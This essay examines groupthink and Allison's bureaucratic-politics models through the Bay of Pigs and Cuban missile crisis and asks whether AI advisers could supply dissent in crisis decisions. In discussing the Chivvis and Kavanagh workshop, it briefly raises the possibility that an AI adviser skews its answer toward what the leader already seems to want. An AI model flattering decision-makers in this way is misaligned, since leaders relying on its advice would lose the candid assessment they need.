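# AI Advisers as a Source of Dissent in Government Crisis Decisions

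## What are groupthink and bureaucratic politics, and what might an AI adviser change?

Heads of government learn about foreign crises mostly from intelligence reports and a small circle of ministers, officers and aides, who rely in turn on the departments they run. This advice can fail because the advisers agree too quickly, or because their departments pass on only some of the facts and options. Two theories from around 1970, both built largely on American cases, still frame the study of these failures. In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis argued that able advisers had endorsed disastrous plans because they wanted to agree with one another. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) argued that a government is a collection of organisations and officials with different aims, and that analysts go wrong when they treat its actions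 as the choices of a single decision-maker.

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives analysis or advice to the people who make the final decision. Today it is usually a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and answers in ordinary language. It might raise objections that people leave unspoken, or it might reinforce the consensus. Which is more likely depends partly on where the advisory process is failing.

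### Groupthink

After the failed landing of CIA-backed Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, President Kennedy asked how he and his advisers could have been so stupid. Janis started from that question. The advisers were plainly not stupid, so he looked for another explanation in the records of that decision and three others that ended badly: the unreadiness at Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the wars in Korea and Vietnam. For contrast, he studied two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) summarises the 1982 edition of his book, which defines groupthink as the way people think when they belong to a cohesive in-group and their striving for unanimity overrides their motivation to appraise the alternatives realistically.

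Groupthink is different from fear of the boss. Janis conceded that a close-knit group should hear more dissent insofar as people who feel accepted worry less about punishment. But he argued that closeness also suppresses dissent. Members absorb the group's norms, above all loyalty to what it has already decided, and each feels an inner pull to believe that the majority's proposal is sound. They censor themselves without quite noticing. A promise not to punish dissenters would therefore do little good, because the members do not see themselves as dissenters.

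In Janis's theory, groupthink requires a cohesive group, but cohesion alone does not cause it. He added what he called structural faults: isolation from outside opinion, a leader who does not stay impartial, no habit of methodical procedure, and members of similar background and outlook. He also added stress. An outside threat raises it, especially when members have little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's. Stress also rises after a recent failure, or when a task seems too hard or every option looks morally wrong. A cabinet in a military crisis can easily meet most of these conditions at once.

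Janis described eight symptoms, which he later sorted into three types. The illustrations below come from his own text.

| Type | Symptom | Illustration in Janis |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation of the group | Illusion of invulnerability | When his intelligence chief reported the loss of radio contact with Japan's aircraft carriers, Admiral Kimmel joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, next to Honolulu. |
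| | Belief in the group's own morality | President Johnson's Tuesday lunch group graded bombing targets in Vietnam on a checklist that included civilian casualties. Janis suspected that the ritual itself eased their consciences. |
| Closed-mindedness | Collective rationalisation | Some planners expected six weeks of air strikes to bring North Vietnam to peace talks. When someone asked "What if they don't?", the answer was that four more weeks would. |
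| | Stereotypes of the opponent | Navy commanders in Hawaii pictured Japan as a midget that would not dare to strike a giant. |
| Pressure toward uniformity | Self-censorship | The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House aide, objected to the Bay of Pigs plan in a memorandum and held back in the meetings. |
| | Illusion of unanimity | Members took silence for full agreement. |
| | Direct pressure on dissenters | Johnson greeted his aide Bill Moyers as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". |
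| | Self-appointed "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information | Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass on the objections of three outsiders who had learned of the Bay of Pigs plan. |

Janis expected these symptoms to lead to defects in how the group makes decisions. The group considers too few alternatives and too few of its own objectives. It does not examine the risks of its preferred option or reconsider the options it has rejected. It searches poorly for information, focuses mostly on whatever supports its choice, and makes no contingency plans. Janis claimed only that these defects make a good outcome less likely.

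The theory as a whole has not held up very well. Rose's review covers 17 case studies, and nearly all of them report groupthink, in settings as different as the fall of France in 1940 and a strike by baseball umpires. This is weak support, because researchers tend to look for groupthink after something has gone wrong. Experiments have supported the theory less. The most ambitious, by Won-Woo Park in 2000, put 64 teams of four through a 50-minute role-play. Ramon Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, a hostile reappraisal that shares its title with Janis's essay, reports that the results supported only two of Park's 23 predictions, and that seven relationships were significant in the direction opposite to the theory. The evidence is especially weak for cohesion, which is central to the theory. Rose notes that studies have often found no link between cohesion and groupthink, partly because every team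 of researchers measured cohesion differently.

The experiments used students who had met that afternoon and had nothing at stake, so they are a poor guide to how a war cabinet behaves. Aldag himself points out that Janis meant the theory for decisions under severe threat, often with little time. There is less evidence from real crises, but it is more favourable to the theory. Herek, Janis and Huth studied 19 Cold War crises in 1987 and found that errors in handling information were associated with unfavourable outcomes. A follow-up, *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), looked for what lay behind such errors and identified five conditions, which included the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership and the lack of methodical procedures, but not cohesion. Leadership also mattered in the experiments that Rose reviews, where groups with open or non-directive leaders generally discussed more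 and produced more options.

So the most trustworthy parts of groupthink theory concern how the leader behaves and what procedure the group follows. This is moderately good news for anyone who wants to add an AI adviser, since a procedure is easier to change than the bonds between colleagues. But a leader who announces a preference at the outset can spoil the discussion even with an AI adviser present.

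### Allison's three models

Allison examined what analysts take for granted when they explain why a state did something. He used the Cuban missile crisis as his test because a small group of men choosing under an ultimate threat to the nation should have fit the usual assumption best. He set out three models, and analysts look for different evidence depending on which one they use.

Model I treats the government as a single rational actor with one set of goals, one list of alternatives and one estimate of each alternative's consequences. The government picks the alternative whose consequences it ranks highest, so the analyst infers its purpose from its actions. Allison cites two specialists on the Soviet Union, Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, who tested possible motives for Moscow's placing missiles in Cuba against the details of the deployment. They rejected the idea that the Soviets were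 only probing American intentions, because the deployment included longer-range missiles that cost more and were easier to spot.

Model II explains the same deployment as the output of large organisations following their routines. Allison compares them to a football team whose quarterback calls a play the team has already practised instead of telling each player how to move. Leaders likewise choose among the programmes their organisations have ready, and they can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" what those organisations do. An analyst using Model II would ask which Soviet organisations were involved in the missile sites and what their existing standing procedures were. The model also applies to advice, since the alternatives that reach a leader, and the estimates attached to them, are products of organisational routine.

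Under Model III, which political scientists call bureaucratic politics, a government's act results from bargaining among officials who hold different posts and different amounts of power. The analyst looks for the players, their manoeuvres and their misunderstandings, asking, for example, who in Moscow wanted missiles in Cuba, who resisted, and what each got in exchange. Allison uses chess as an illustration. An observer who sees only the board assumes that one person is moving the black pieces to win. But suppose black's rook makes a move that helps to lose a black knight for no comparable gain, and that this move makes the rook the chief guardian of the palace on its side of the board. Whoever controls the rook has good reason to make that move, even though it makes little sense for black as a whole.

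Scholars have since disputed how well Models II and III fit the crisis, but the contrast with Janis does not depend on the details. Janis places the failure inside a group whose members agree too readily, while Allison places it among organisations and officials with different aims and information. The two problems therefore need different remedies. A president's inner circle can argue openly and still choose from a list of options that one department drew up to suit itself. Departments can also fight bitterly when the four or five people the president trusts have already made up their minds.

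Sometimes one event fits both accounts. Janis treats Rusk's silence as a symptom of groupthink, in which a loyal member protected the group's peace of mind. But the three people whose warnings Rusk withheld were his own under-secretary, his intelligence chief and the head of the government's information agency, none of whom had a part in the discussion. A reader of Allison would ask what Rusk stood to lose by speaking for them. An AI that sharpened the debate among those present would not have given them those warnings.

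### Three jobs for an AI adviser

People who propose an AI adviser often have different jobs in mind, and a system could do one of them well and another badly.

An AI adviser could criticise the favoured plan. Janis's sixth recommendation gives this role to a devil's advocate, a member who challenges the majority's case at every meeting as a good lawyer would. A machine appears to have some advantages in the role, because it has no career to protect and no friendships in the group, and it can produce objections in seconds. It needs access to the plan and the assumptions behind it, and listeners who do not dismiss its objections.

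An AI adviser could offer another reading of the adversary. Janis recommended that a group facing a rival nation spend a sizeable block of time, perhaps a whole session, surveying the warning signals and writing alternative scenarios of the rival's intentions. Kimmel's staff never tried to see the situation as Japan's leaders saw it. Such scenarios could draw on Allison's models, in which a hostile act may come from a deliberate plan, from a routine that nobody at the top ordered, or from a quarrel within the other government. Leaders under stress tend to assume a deliberate plan. An AI adviser could remind them of the other two possibilities, provided that it understands the adversary better than the group does.

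An AI adviser could also carry a junior official's objection. Janis wanted each member to discuss the group's deliberations with trusted associates in his own department and report their reactions, which leaves the member free to report selectively. An AI system might instead collect objections from desk officers and analysts and put them directly before the leader. This dissent is authentic because a person holds it, and that person may know something the leader does not. The system would need little skill at argument for this task, but it would need access to people far down the hierarchy and some assurance that their superiors cannot edit what they send.

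Criticizing the plan is mostly a response to groupthink, while relaying objections is mostly a response to the problems Allison described. Suppose an air force gives a president's advisers a target list that omits a third of the enemy's missiles. An AI critic working from the same list may find every flaw in the reasoning but miss the error in the data. To learn about the missing missiles, the president needs to hear from the analyst who doubts the count.

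### The hope and the fear

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, applied both theories to AI. Then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, they invented a crisis in which China blockades Taiwan. They convened experts on technology and on the region to discuss it, and at one point offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose courses of military action and explain the likely consequences. The discussion measured nothing, and the article reports no comparison of decisions with and without the assistant. The article is useful because it clearly states what one might hope for and fear from such an assistant.

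An AI adviser might break up groupthink. It could suggest ideas from outside the group's habits, attack the preferred strategy as a red team does (a unit assigned to argue against a plan or to reason as the enemy would), and check that the advisers had considered every major alternative. It might also weaken anchoring, the tendency to fixate on the first option presented, and the similar tendency to favor whatever people heard last. All this would take time. American officials had promoted military AI as a way to speed up decisions, but the workshop pointed to ways it might slow them down. Chivvis and Kavanagh thought the delay could be worthwhile if it led to better choices.

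The fear is that the group would converge on the AI's recommendation. One expert compared having an AI at a National Security Council meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. If advisers believe the system knows more than they do, an intelligence analyst may hesitate to contradict it, especially under time pressure. Experienced people with unusual ideas would then drop out of the discussion, and requiring a human to make the final decision would not bring them back. In Janis's terms, the AI would have become a leader who is not impartial and whose opinion everyone knows too early. Chivvis and Kavanagh do not consider whether the system might also skew its answer toward what the leader already seems to want.

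The experts' response to the AI assistant fits neither picture neatly. They immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to weigh its suggestions against those of the people present. This is some reason, though not a strong one, to doubt that deference is automatic. Several of the participants were technology specialists, the assistant was new to them, and the crisis was not real. Officials who had relied on a system for two years and found it usually right might behave quite differently, so the paper emphasizes training and prior experience with the system's errors.

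The organisers also told the group that China had put an AI system deep into its decision-making chain and removed the human. The experts then found Chinese intentions very hard to interpret, because they could not tell whether a person or a program had made a given move. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect that officials would mostly treat an aggressive move by such a system as intended, even though it could equally be a malfunction. They cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing of Americans when the adversary's weapon used AI than when only a human operator was involved. An AI adviser that offered rival explanations would be useful in such cases, if officials considered them.

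The article is more pessimistic about bureaucratic politics. Developers' choices and assumptions shape an AI system, so one built by the Department of Defense might recommend different actions from one built outside the government. The best-funded departments are likely to own the most capable systems. If that means the Department of Defense, it would gain influence in a crisis while others, such as the State Department, would lose it. Officials from other departments might also mistake its system for a neutral observer.

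## Did better group procedure separate the missile crisis from the Bay of Pigs?

Janis based much of his case for better procedure on one comparison. In April 1961, President Kennedy approved a landing at the Bay of Pigs that collapsed within three days. In October 1962, he took advice about Cuba from many of the same people, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles without a war. Because the advisers had hardly become more capable in eighteen months, Janis credited the better outcome to the way they worked together. Historians have since learned much more about both decisions, and researchers have tested his theory on other crises and in the laboratory.

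### The landing of April 1961

Kennedy's aides later claimed that he had inherited the Bay of Pigs invasion plan from President Eisenhower. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a survey of the historical literature, Morgan (2023) sides with newer research by Irwin Gellman, who found that Eisenhower approved limited training of Cuban exiles in March 1960 but never an amphibious assault. The landing plan was mainly the CIA's work and took shape during Kennedy's first months in office.

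On 11 March 1961 Richard Bissell, the CIA's deputy director for plans, proposed to land about 1,400 exiles near Trinidad, a town on Cuba's south coast at the foot of the Escambray mountains. Kennedy thought this too conspicuous and wanted a quiet landing that the United States could disown. Four days later the CIA came back with the Bay of Pigs, a thinly populated stretch of swampy coast farther west. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, had given the Trinidad plan a "fair" chance of success. The general who ran their review later said he had meant about 30 per cent, but the written review contained no number, and the civilians took "fair" as encouragement.

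The new plan kept the old plan's assumptions. It still assumed that the United States could deny its role because the world would accept the landing as an affair among Cubans, and that the landing would set off sabotage and revolt behind Castro's lines. The planners also told Kennedy that if things went badly, the men could escape to the Escambray mountains and carry on as guerrillas. That had made sense when the landing was planned for Trinidad, but the Bay of Pigs is about 80 miles from the mountains, with swamp in between. Schlesinger later admitted that he and his colleagues had not fully grasped this.

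Two people objected in writing. Senator William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, gave Kennedy a memorandum on 30 March arguing that Castro was a nuisance rather than a mortal danger and that an invasion would damage America's standing. Kennedy took him to the decisive meeting on 4 April, where Fulbright repeated his case. Kennedy then went round the table asking the others whether they favoured the plan, but did not ask them to answer Fulbright. Most endorsed the landing, and Kennedy did not call on Schlesinger.

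Schlesinger sent the president a memorandum the next day. He warned that people everywhere would hold the United States responsible, whatever the invaders' nationality, and that a long civil war was more likely than a quick revolt. But in the meetings he asked only a few mild questions. He later explained that, as a professor new to government, he found it hard to contradict two cabinet secretaries and the Joint Chiefs. Janis adds that Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, took him aside at a birthday party and told him not to push his objections further, because the president had made up his mind.

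Kennedy therefore had well-written dissents from two people he respected, but no procedure required the planners to reply to them. He also had no independent estimate of the operation's chances, since the CIA officers who had designed it were the ones who told him how likely it was to work. To keep it secret, they had withheld the details from the agency's own intelligence analysts and from the State Department's Cuba desk.

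On 15 April exile pilots in old American bombers, painted to look like Cuban planes, attacked Castro's airfields. The cover story was exposed almost at once, and Kennedy called off the next strike. The exiles landed on 17 April. No revolt followed, and none of them reached the Escambray mountains. Within three days Castro's forces had killed more than a hundred of them and begun rounding up nearly 1,200 prisoners.

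### October 1962, as Janis told it

The CIA's director, his deputy and Bissell lost their posts, and Kennedy came to distrust the agency and, to a lesser extent, his generals. According to Janis's book, he also changed the way his advisers worked. When a U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy assembled the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, which first met on 16 October. He asked its members to think as sceptical generalists and not as spokesmen for their departments. Robert Kennedy and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen were assigned to challenge weak arguments, whoever made them. The group questioned outsiders and specialists, such as Llewellyn Thompson, who had just returned from serving as ambassador in Moscow.

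Kennedy also stayed away from several meetings, partly to keep up his public schedule while the discovery remained secret, but Robert Kennedy noticed that people spoke more freely without the president. During that week the ExComm split into subgroups, one for an air strike and one for a naval blockade. Each wrote out its plan, including what to do if the plan failed. The subgroups then exchanged papers, criticized each other's plans and revised their own. Nobody had asked Bissell to put his Bay of Pigs plan through a similar process.

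Kennedy at first favoured an air strike. By 21 October he preferred the blockade, and as a last check he questioned General Walter Sweeney, the air force commander who would have run the attack. Sweeney confirmed that even a large strike would destroy only 90 to 95 per cent of the missiles. A strike would also have killed many Russians and left no room for diplomacy. The blockade gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to think and kept the harsher options open.

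### What the tapes changed

Janis wrote his book without access to President Kennedy's secret recordings of the meetings. He relied on memoirs, and two of his main witnesses were the men he praised as critics. Morgan notes that Robert Kennedy drafted his account, *Thirteen Days*, to help his presidential campaign, and that Sorensen edited it heavily before publication. On the tapes, Robert Kennedy is less consistently calm and sceptical than in his book. On the first day, he wondered aloud whether the United States might stage an incident as a pretext for invasion.

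The recordings matter most for Saturday 27 October. The ExComm had a rambling letter from Khrushchev offering to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A second letter then arrived that also demanded the removal of the American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Most members wanted to accept the first offer and ignore the second. Kennedy wanted to include the Jupiters, which were obsolete, because Khrushchev could then present the outcome as a success. He kept returning to the trade. During the discussion, the group learned that one U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace and that Soviet troops had shot down another over Cuba, killing its pilot. Kennedy had said that he would answer a shootdown by attacking the battery responsible, but he decided not to.

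President Kennedy accepted the majority's letter, which promised not to invade Cuba and did not mention Turkey, and adjourned the meeting at 7.45 p.m. Then he asked his brother and a few others to stay. He told them he would also secretly promise to withdraw the Jupiter missiles from Turkey in four or five months, and he swore them to silence. Robert Kennedy took the offer to the Soviet ambassador that night, and Khrushchev and his colleagues accepted it the next morning. The rest of the ExComm did not know the full terms of the deal.

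This fits poorly with Janis's contrast. On the most dangerous day of the crisis, the group was close to agreeing on the riskier answer, and the president was the one resisting it. He got his way by moving the decision from the group to a small, loyal, secretive circle, the sort of body that groupthink theory warns against. But the recordings also offer Janis some support, because they show advisers continuing to disagree with the president when his preference was obvious, which almost nobody had done in April 1961.

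The first week also looks less orderly. The sociologist David Gibson, whose work Morgan summarises, studied the recordings sentence by sentence, noting who interrupted whom and which topics the speakers dropped. Nobody made a convincing case that a blockade alone would force Khrushchev to remove the missiles. In Gibson's account, the blockade won partly because members, to agree at each stage, stopped discussing some of its risks, above all that they might later have to bomb missiles that had become operational. He also concludes that members adjusted to the president's leanings once they knew them. The ExComm examined some doubts thoroughly but suppressed others, as Janis's unsuccessful groups had done.

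Historians have also revised the story of 1961. The documents, oral histories and memoirs that appeared in the quarter-century after Janis's book suggest that the advisers' wish for harmony mattered less than he thought. On this reading, Kennedy judged his options mainly by their political consequences. He had attacked the Republicans over Cuba in the 1960 campaign, and cancelling the operation would have sent home 1,400 angry exiles who could accuse him of weakness. A critic who proved the plan militarily weak would have addressed only part of Kennedy's concern, because he was also weighing the political damage of cancelling it.

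### Procedure, judgement, experience or luck

Better procedure probably helped prevent an air strike in the first week. Kennedy initially preferred one, and if his advisers had simply endorsed it, as the advisers of 1961 endorsed the landing, bombing could have begun within days. The exchange of papers forced each camp to say what it would do next, and the week of secrecy gave the group time to absorb the objections.

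Kennedy's own judgement explains more about the last Saturday of the crisis than group procedure does. He saw that the Jupiter missiles were worth little and that Khrushchev needed something to show for his retreat, and he kept to this view against the majority. Some statistical evidence also suggests that the leader matters. In *Explaining groupthink*, Schafer (1999) tested whether leaders' psychological traits were linked to signs of groupthink in their governments. Only conceptual complexity, roughly how many sides of a question a person tends to see, had a strong link. Leaders who scored highest on the need for control or for warm relations also averaged more signs of groupthink than those who scored lowest.

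It is hard to separate either factor from experience. Kennedy changed his procedures because of the Bay of Pigs, and his questions to Sweeney reflected his experience of having once accepted "fair" without asking for a number. The two problems also differed. In 1961 an agency brought him a nearly finished operation and pressed him to approve it before the opportunity passed. In 1962 he was responding to another government's surprise move, with no single plan before him and no department that had spent a year promoting one.

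Luck also affected the outcome of the missile crisis. Khrushchev had forbidden his troops to fire on U-2s, but a battery crew who believed an invasion was imminent asked permission to fire, and a deputy commander gave it. Four Soviet submarines with nuclear torpedoes were near the blockade line while American ships dropped signalling charges to make them surface. Washington had explained the signals to the Kremlin, but there is no evidence that the explanation reached the captains. The Soviets had also sent more than a hundred short-range nuclear warheads to Cuba for use against an invading force, and American officials did not learn of them for 30 years. If the blockade failed, Kennedy's next step was still an air strike followed by an invasion. Had one of these events gone differently, historians might now see the ExComm's subgroups and its two critics as signs of overconfidence.

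The Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis differ in too many ways to settle how much procedure contributed. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of groupthink research (Esser, 1998), reports a cleaner comparison by Clark McCauley (1989), who split the missile crisis into two decisions. The group first decided quickly, with little debate, that the missiles called for a tough military response, which McCauley classed as groupthink. It then considered carefully what form the response should take. The people, the stress and the president were the same in both decisions. McCauley also found five of eight conditions for groupthink in both the careful choice of a blockade and the Bay of Pigs decision, so the number of conditions did not distinguish the good decision from the bad one.

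### Groupthink under test

In 1992 Philip Tetlock and four colleagues published the most thorough study of historical cases. They examined the seven cases Janis had analysed and three he had suggested: Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Germany, the rescue of the American ship *Mayaguez* from Cambodia in 1975, and the failed attempt to free American hostages in Iran in 1980. For each case they used a Q-sort, in which raters arrange a fixed set of statements by how well each describes the group. The raters sorted the statements to match the account in a particular historical book or article. Tetlock's team then compared the results with ideal portraits of groupthink, of other kinds of bad decision-making and of vigilant decision-making.

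Esser reports that the portraits matched Janis's classification of all seven of his cases. Chamberlain's cabinet also fitted the groupthink pattern. The two rescue missions did not, although the hostage mission ended in disaster, so careful deliberation does not guarantee success. Tetlock's team also tested the theory as a chain of causes. Striving for agreement was strongly linked to faults of structure and procedure, but only weakly to cohesion and a threatening situation. It led in turn to the symptoms of groupthink and to poor decision-making. The study is much better evidence than a single historian's impression, but its raters could only be as accurate as the books they read, and the early books on the missile crisis were generous to Kennedy's circle.

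Schafer and Crichlow avoided part of this problem by using the 19 Cold War crises that Herek, Janis and Huth had assembled for another purpose. *Antecedents of groupthink* linked five conditions to faulty decision-making, including overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness and pressure toward uniformity. It found no such link for two of Janis's conditions, similar backgrounds among the members and a recent failure. The result for recent failure fits Kennedy's history, since the humiliation of 1961 seems to have made him more careful. The role of similarity remains unsettled, because McCauley had found it to be one of his best predictors, along with isolation and a leader who promotes his own solution. A later regression study, *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow 2002), found that the group's structure and its handling of information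 were both related to the level of conflict and to how well a crisis turned out for national interests. The circumstances of the crisis mattered very little. These correlations may arise simply because good leaders produce both good procedure and good results.

Laboratory studies can change one thing at a time, and Esser found eleven of them. They gave little support to Janis's view that cohesion was the most important cause of groupthink. Researchers tried to create cohesion by grouping friends together, telling strangers that their personalities matched, and offering prizes to the best team. Two experiments found no effect. In another, by Carrie Leana, members of the *less* cohesive groups censored themselves more. A meta-analysis by Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled nine studies and found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though there was some sign that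 cohesion did harm in large groups whose members were bound by liking for one another rather than by commitment to the task.

The findings on leaders were more consistent. In an experiment by Matie Flowers, groups played school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher, and each member held some facts that the others lacked. Groups whose leader was trained to be directive used fewer of the available facts and proposed fewer solutions. Leana had groups decide in what order to lay off six employees. When the leader announced a preference early, the group tended to adopt it, but its members privately agreed with the decision less than members of other groups agreed with theirs. In one study, however, groups whose leaders pushed a solution considered more alternatives. Better procedure helped in most of the experiments that varied it. In one of them, groups that had to be unanimous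 made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority.

Leana's finding about private disagreement concerns a point on which Janis may have been wrong. He thought that members of such groups come to believe in the majority's plan, but McCauley concluded that some members went along with the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions without being convinced. Schlesinger was plainly one of them. This matters for an AI adviser because members who hide their doubts need only a safe way to tell the leader, while a group that has truly convinced itself needs someone to raise objections its members do not have.

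Defenders of the theory have answered the bad results in several ways. Marlene Turner and colleagues argued that most experiments had created the wrong kind of cohesion. In their view, members must see themselves as a group and want to protect its image, and strangers who have been told they are compatible do not. James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer compared groupthink to a medical syndrome, which a doctor can diagnose from the overall pattern even when some symptoms are absent. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller had insisted that a study supports the theory only if all the elements appear, which is surely too strict for a messy crisis. But the looser standard makes the theory hard to refute. When Bertram Raven argued that Nixon's aides during Watergate had not been a close-knit group, Janis replied that the group that mattered was five people, not Raven's twelve.

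Robert Baron instead argued in 2005, as Rose reports, that groupthink is far more widespread than Janis had envisioned. Suppressed dissent, inflated confidence and contempt for rivals appear in everyday groups that face no crisis and whose members are not especially close. This explains why experimenters could not produce or remove the symptoms by changing a group's cohesion. It also weakens groupthink as an explanation of particular disasters, because something most groups do most of the time cannot by itself explain why one plan failed and another succeeded.

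The best-supported parts of groupthink theory concern leaders who state a preference too soon and groups that stop looking for information. Historical and laboratory studies support these parts, and both problems were present in April 1961. There is very little support for cohesion as the main cause. In 1998 Esser thought it was too early to judge the theory as a whole, and experiments since then have not produced more favourable results.

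### An imaginary AI in 1962 and 1973

The idea of adding an AI to the ExComm is older than today's language models. Berkoff (1997), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a master's thesis by a US Army major at the Naval Postgraduate School, asked what an AI would have changed in the missile crisis and in the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel and the Nixon administration put American nuclear forces on alert. Berkoff imagined but did not build a system that could reason, learn, search every source, profile foreign leaders and simulate the results of each option. He then went through known obstacles to good decisions, from stress to departmental rivalry, and argued case by case that the system would have reduced them.

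He faults the ExComm for keeping to a two-week timetable after new intelligence showed it was too long, for not asking who controlled the nuclear warheads in Cuba, and for making no plans in case of a nuclear exchange. The AI he proposes would have reopened each question as the evidence changed. It would have pointed out, for example, that unfinished storage bunkers did not prove the warheads were absent, since the Soviets could have put them somewhere else. It could also have added simulated members with different outlooks to a small group. And it would have warned Kennedy that the navy's routine for hunting submarines conflicted with his wish to avoid an accidental clash.

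For 1973, Berkoff considers the Washington Special Actions Group, the crisis committee that Henry Kissinger dominated. The group had about an hour to decide on the worldwide alert. Berkoff thinks an AI could have offered alternatives, such as alerting only some of the forces, and would have recognised the signs of the coming attack, which the CIA had missed.

Berkoff's thesis assumes most of what it sets out to show, because an adviser defined as impartial, well informed and faster than any human will of course improve the decision. He concedes early on that engineers build their own biases into software, but he doesn't apply this to his cases. His own account of 1973 shows why it matters. The CIA relied on Israeli intelligence, which did not expect a war, and a 1971 CIA handbook described Arab soldiers as lacking the physical and cultural qualities needed for effective military service.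 An AI working from those files would have had apparently good reason to agree with the analysts. In September 1962, American intelligence agencies likewise judged that the Soviets would probably not send nuclear missiles to Cuba, because they had never placed any outside their own territory. A system that reasons from precedent could easily have reached the same conclusion.

Berkoff's AI also makes the missile crisis worse in some passages, although he does not present them that way. He writes that its balanced analysis could have led Kennedy to drop the extensive safeguards he had ordered against an accidental war. He thinks it might have found a way for Kennedy to keep the Jupiters in Turkey, though removing them let Khrushchev retreat with some dignity. He also allows that if the AI had discovered the warheads in Cuba, the added pressure could have pushed the ExComm toward an air strike.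 More information and faster analysis would then have strengthened the case for the option that Kennedy was right to reject.

### What an AI could have refuted in 1961

A fairer version of the exercise limits the AI to documents that existed at the time. Suppose that in the first week of April 1961 Kennedy had a present-day language model with access to White House papers, newspapers and the reports the CIA and the Pentagon had sent over, but not to the planners' own files. How well could it have tested each assumption?

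| Assumption | What the White House could have checked | What only the planners knew |
|---|---|---|
| The United States can deny its part. | On 10 January the *New York Times* had reported on its front page that Americans were training an anti-Castro force in Guatemala. | Nothing that it needed. |
| The men can escape to the Escambray. | A map, set beside the change of landing site on 15 March. | The CIA had trained most of the men for a conventional landing and had not prepared them for this retreat. |
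| Cubans will rise against Castro. | A 1960 opinion poll found strong support for him, and an intelligence estimate of December 1960 described his regime as firmly in control. | The CIA had no good evidence that large numbers would join the invaders. |
| The brigade can win without American forces. | The Joint Chiefs had made final success depend on a sizeable uprising or on substantial reinforcements. | A CIA task force had concluded in November 1960 that such a landing was unachievable except jointly with the Defense Department. |

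The claim of deniability would have been the easiest to refute, and Schlesinger had in effect already refuted it. Kennedy took the problem seriously, but he responded by making the operation smaller and quieter, which reduced its already slim chances. An AI that raised the same objection might have had the same effect. To do better, it would have had to trace how each change affected the rest of the plan. For example, when the CIA moved the landing from Trinidad to the Bay of Pigs, it removed the reason for believing that the invaders could escape to the mountains. Checking both versions of the plan against a map was probably the most useful thing an AI could have done that month, and it required no secret information or courage.

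The uprising was harder to judge. The poll, by the American researcher Lloyd Free, covered only Cubans in cities and towns and was almost a year old, and Castro had lost many supporters since. An AI could have told Kennedy that the available evidence pointed against a revolt, but it could not have ruled one out. Bissell could have replied that he had better sources, though Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's inspector general, found after the defeat that Bissell did not.

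An AI might have made more progress by reading the papers together. The Joint Chiefs thought the landing needed either an uprising or reinforcements to succeed in the end. The intelligence agencies thought Castro's hold on power was secure. Kennedy had made clear to the planners that he would not send American troops, and he told the press so on 12 April. Anyone who combined these three positions could have seen that the plan had no route to victory. None of them was hidden from the president, but no single adviser had the task of combining them.

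The decisive paragraph is easy to pick out once the outcome is known, but an AI in April 1961 would have produced dozens of other warnings, many of them wrong or trivial. The president would also have had to make the planners answer the AI's warnings, which Kennedy had not done with Fulbright's objections.

The November 1960 judgement would have been far more damaging to the plan than anything in the White House. CIA officers wrote it while preparing to brief Kennedy as president-elect, but as far as the surviving record shows, nobody passed it on to him, so an AI adviser in the White House could not have quoted it. Another assumption may not have been in any file. In notes that a historian found after his death, Allen Dulles, the CIA's director at the time, admitted that he and his colleagues had expected Kennedy to give way and send whatever forces were needed to save the exiles once they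 were in trouble on the beach. An AI adviser could have suggested that Kennedy ask Dulles what would happen if the landing failed and the president kept his word, but the question would have been useful only if Dulles answered honestly.

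## How do government agencies shape advice, and would an AI escape their influence?

The CIA judgement most damaging to the Bay of Pigs plan apparently never left the agency. Agencies lose, delay and reshape information in their ordinary work, often without anyone meaning to mislead the president. Allison's Model II attributes this to agency routines, and his Model III to bargaining among the officials who run the agencies. An AI adviser would depend on information the agencies collected, and one of them would probably have bought the system and set it up.

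### What agencies notice

The chiefs of American intelligence met on 19 September 1962 and judged that the Soviets would not place offensive missiles in Cuba, though their own organisations already held clues to the contrary. Shipping analysts had noticed two Soviet lumber ships with large hatches riding high in the water, which suggested a bulky but light cargo. Castro's private pilot had boasted after a night of drinking in Havana that Cuba had atomic weapons. A CIA agent had seen the rear end of a strategic missile on a Cuban road.

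Allison showed why these clues did not add up to a warning. The agent saw the missile on 12 September, but his report had to pass secretly from one agent to another to leave Cuba and did not reach CIA headquarters until 21 September. The pilot's boast was among the thousands of refugees' stories that CIA staff were checking in Florida. They had reason to be careful, because the agency's file of reports about missiles in Cuba for 1959, before the Soviets had sent any arms, was five inches thick. The shipping report reached Washington, but the experts there knew that the Soviet Union was short of ships and saw nothing strange in its use of lumber carriers.

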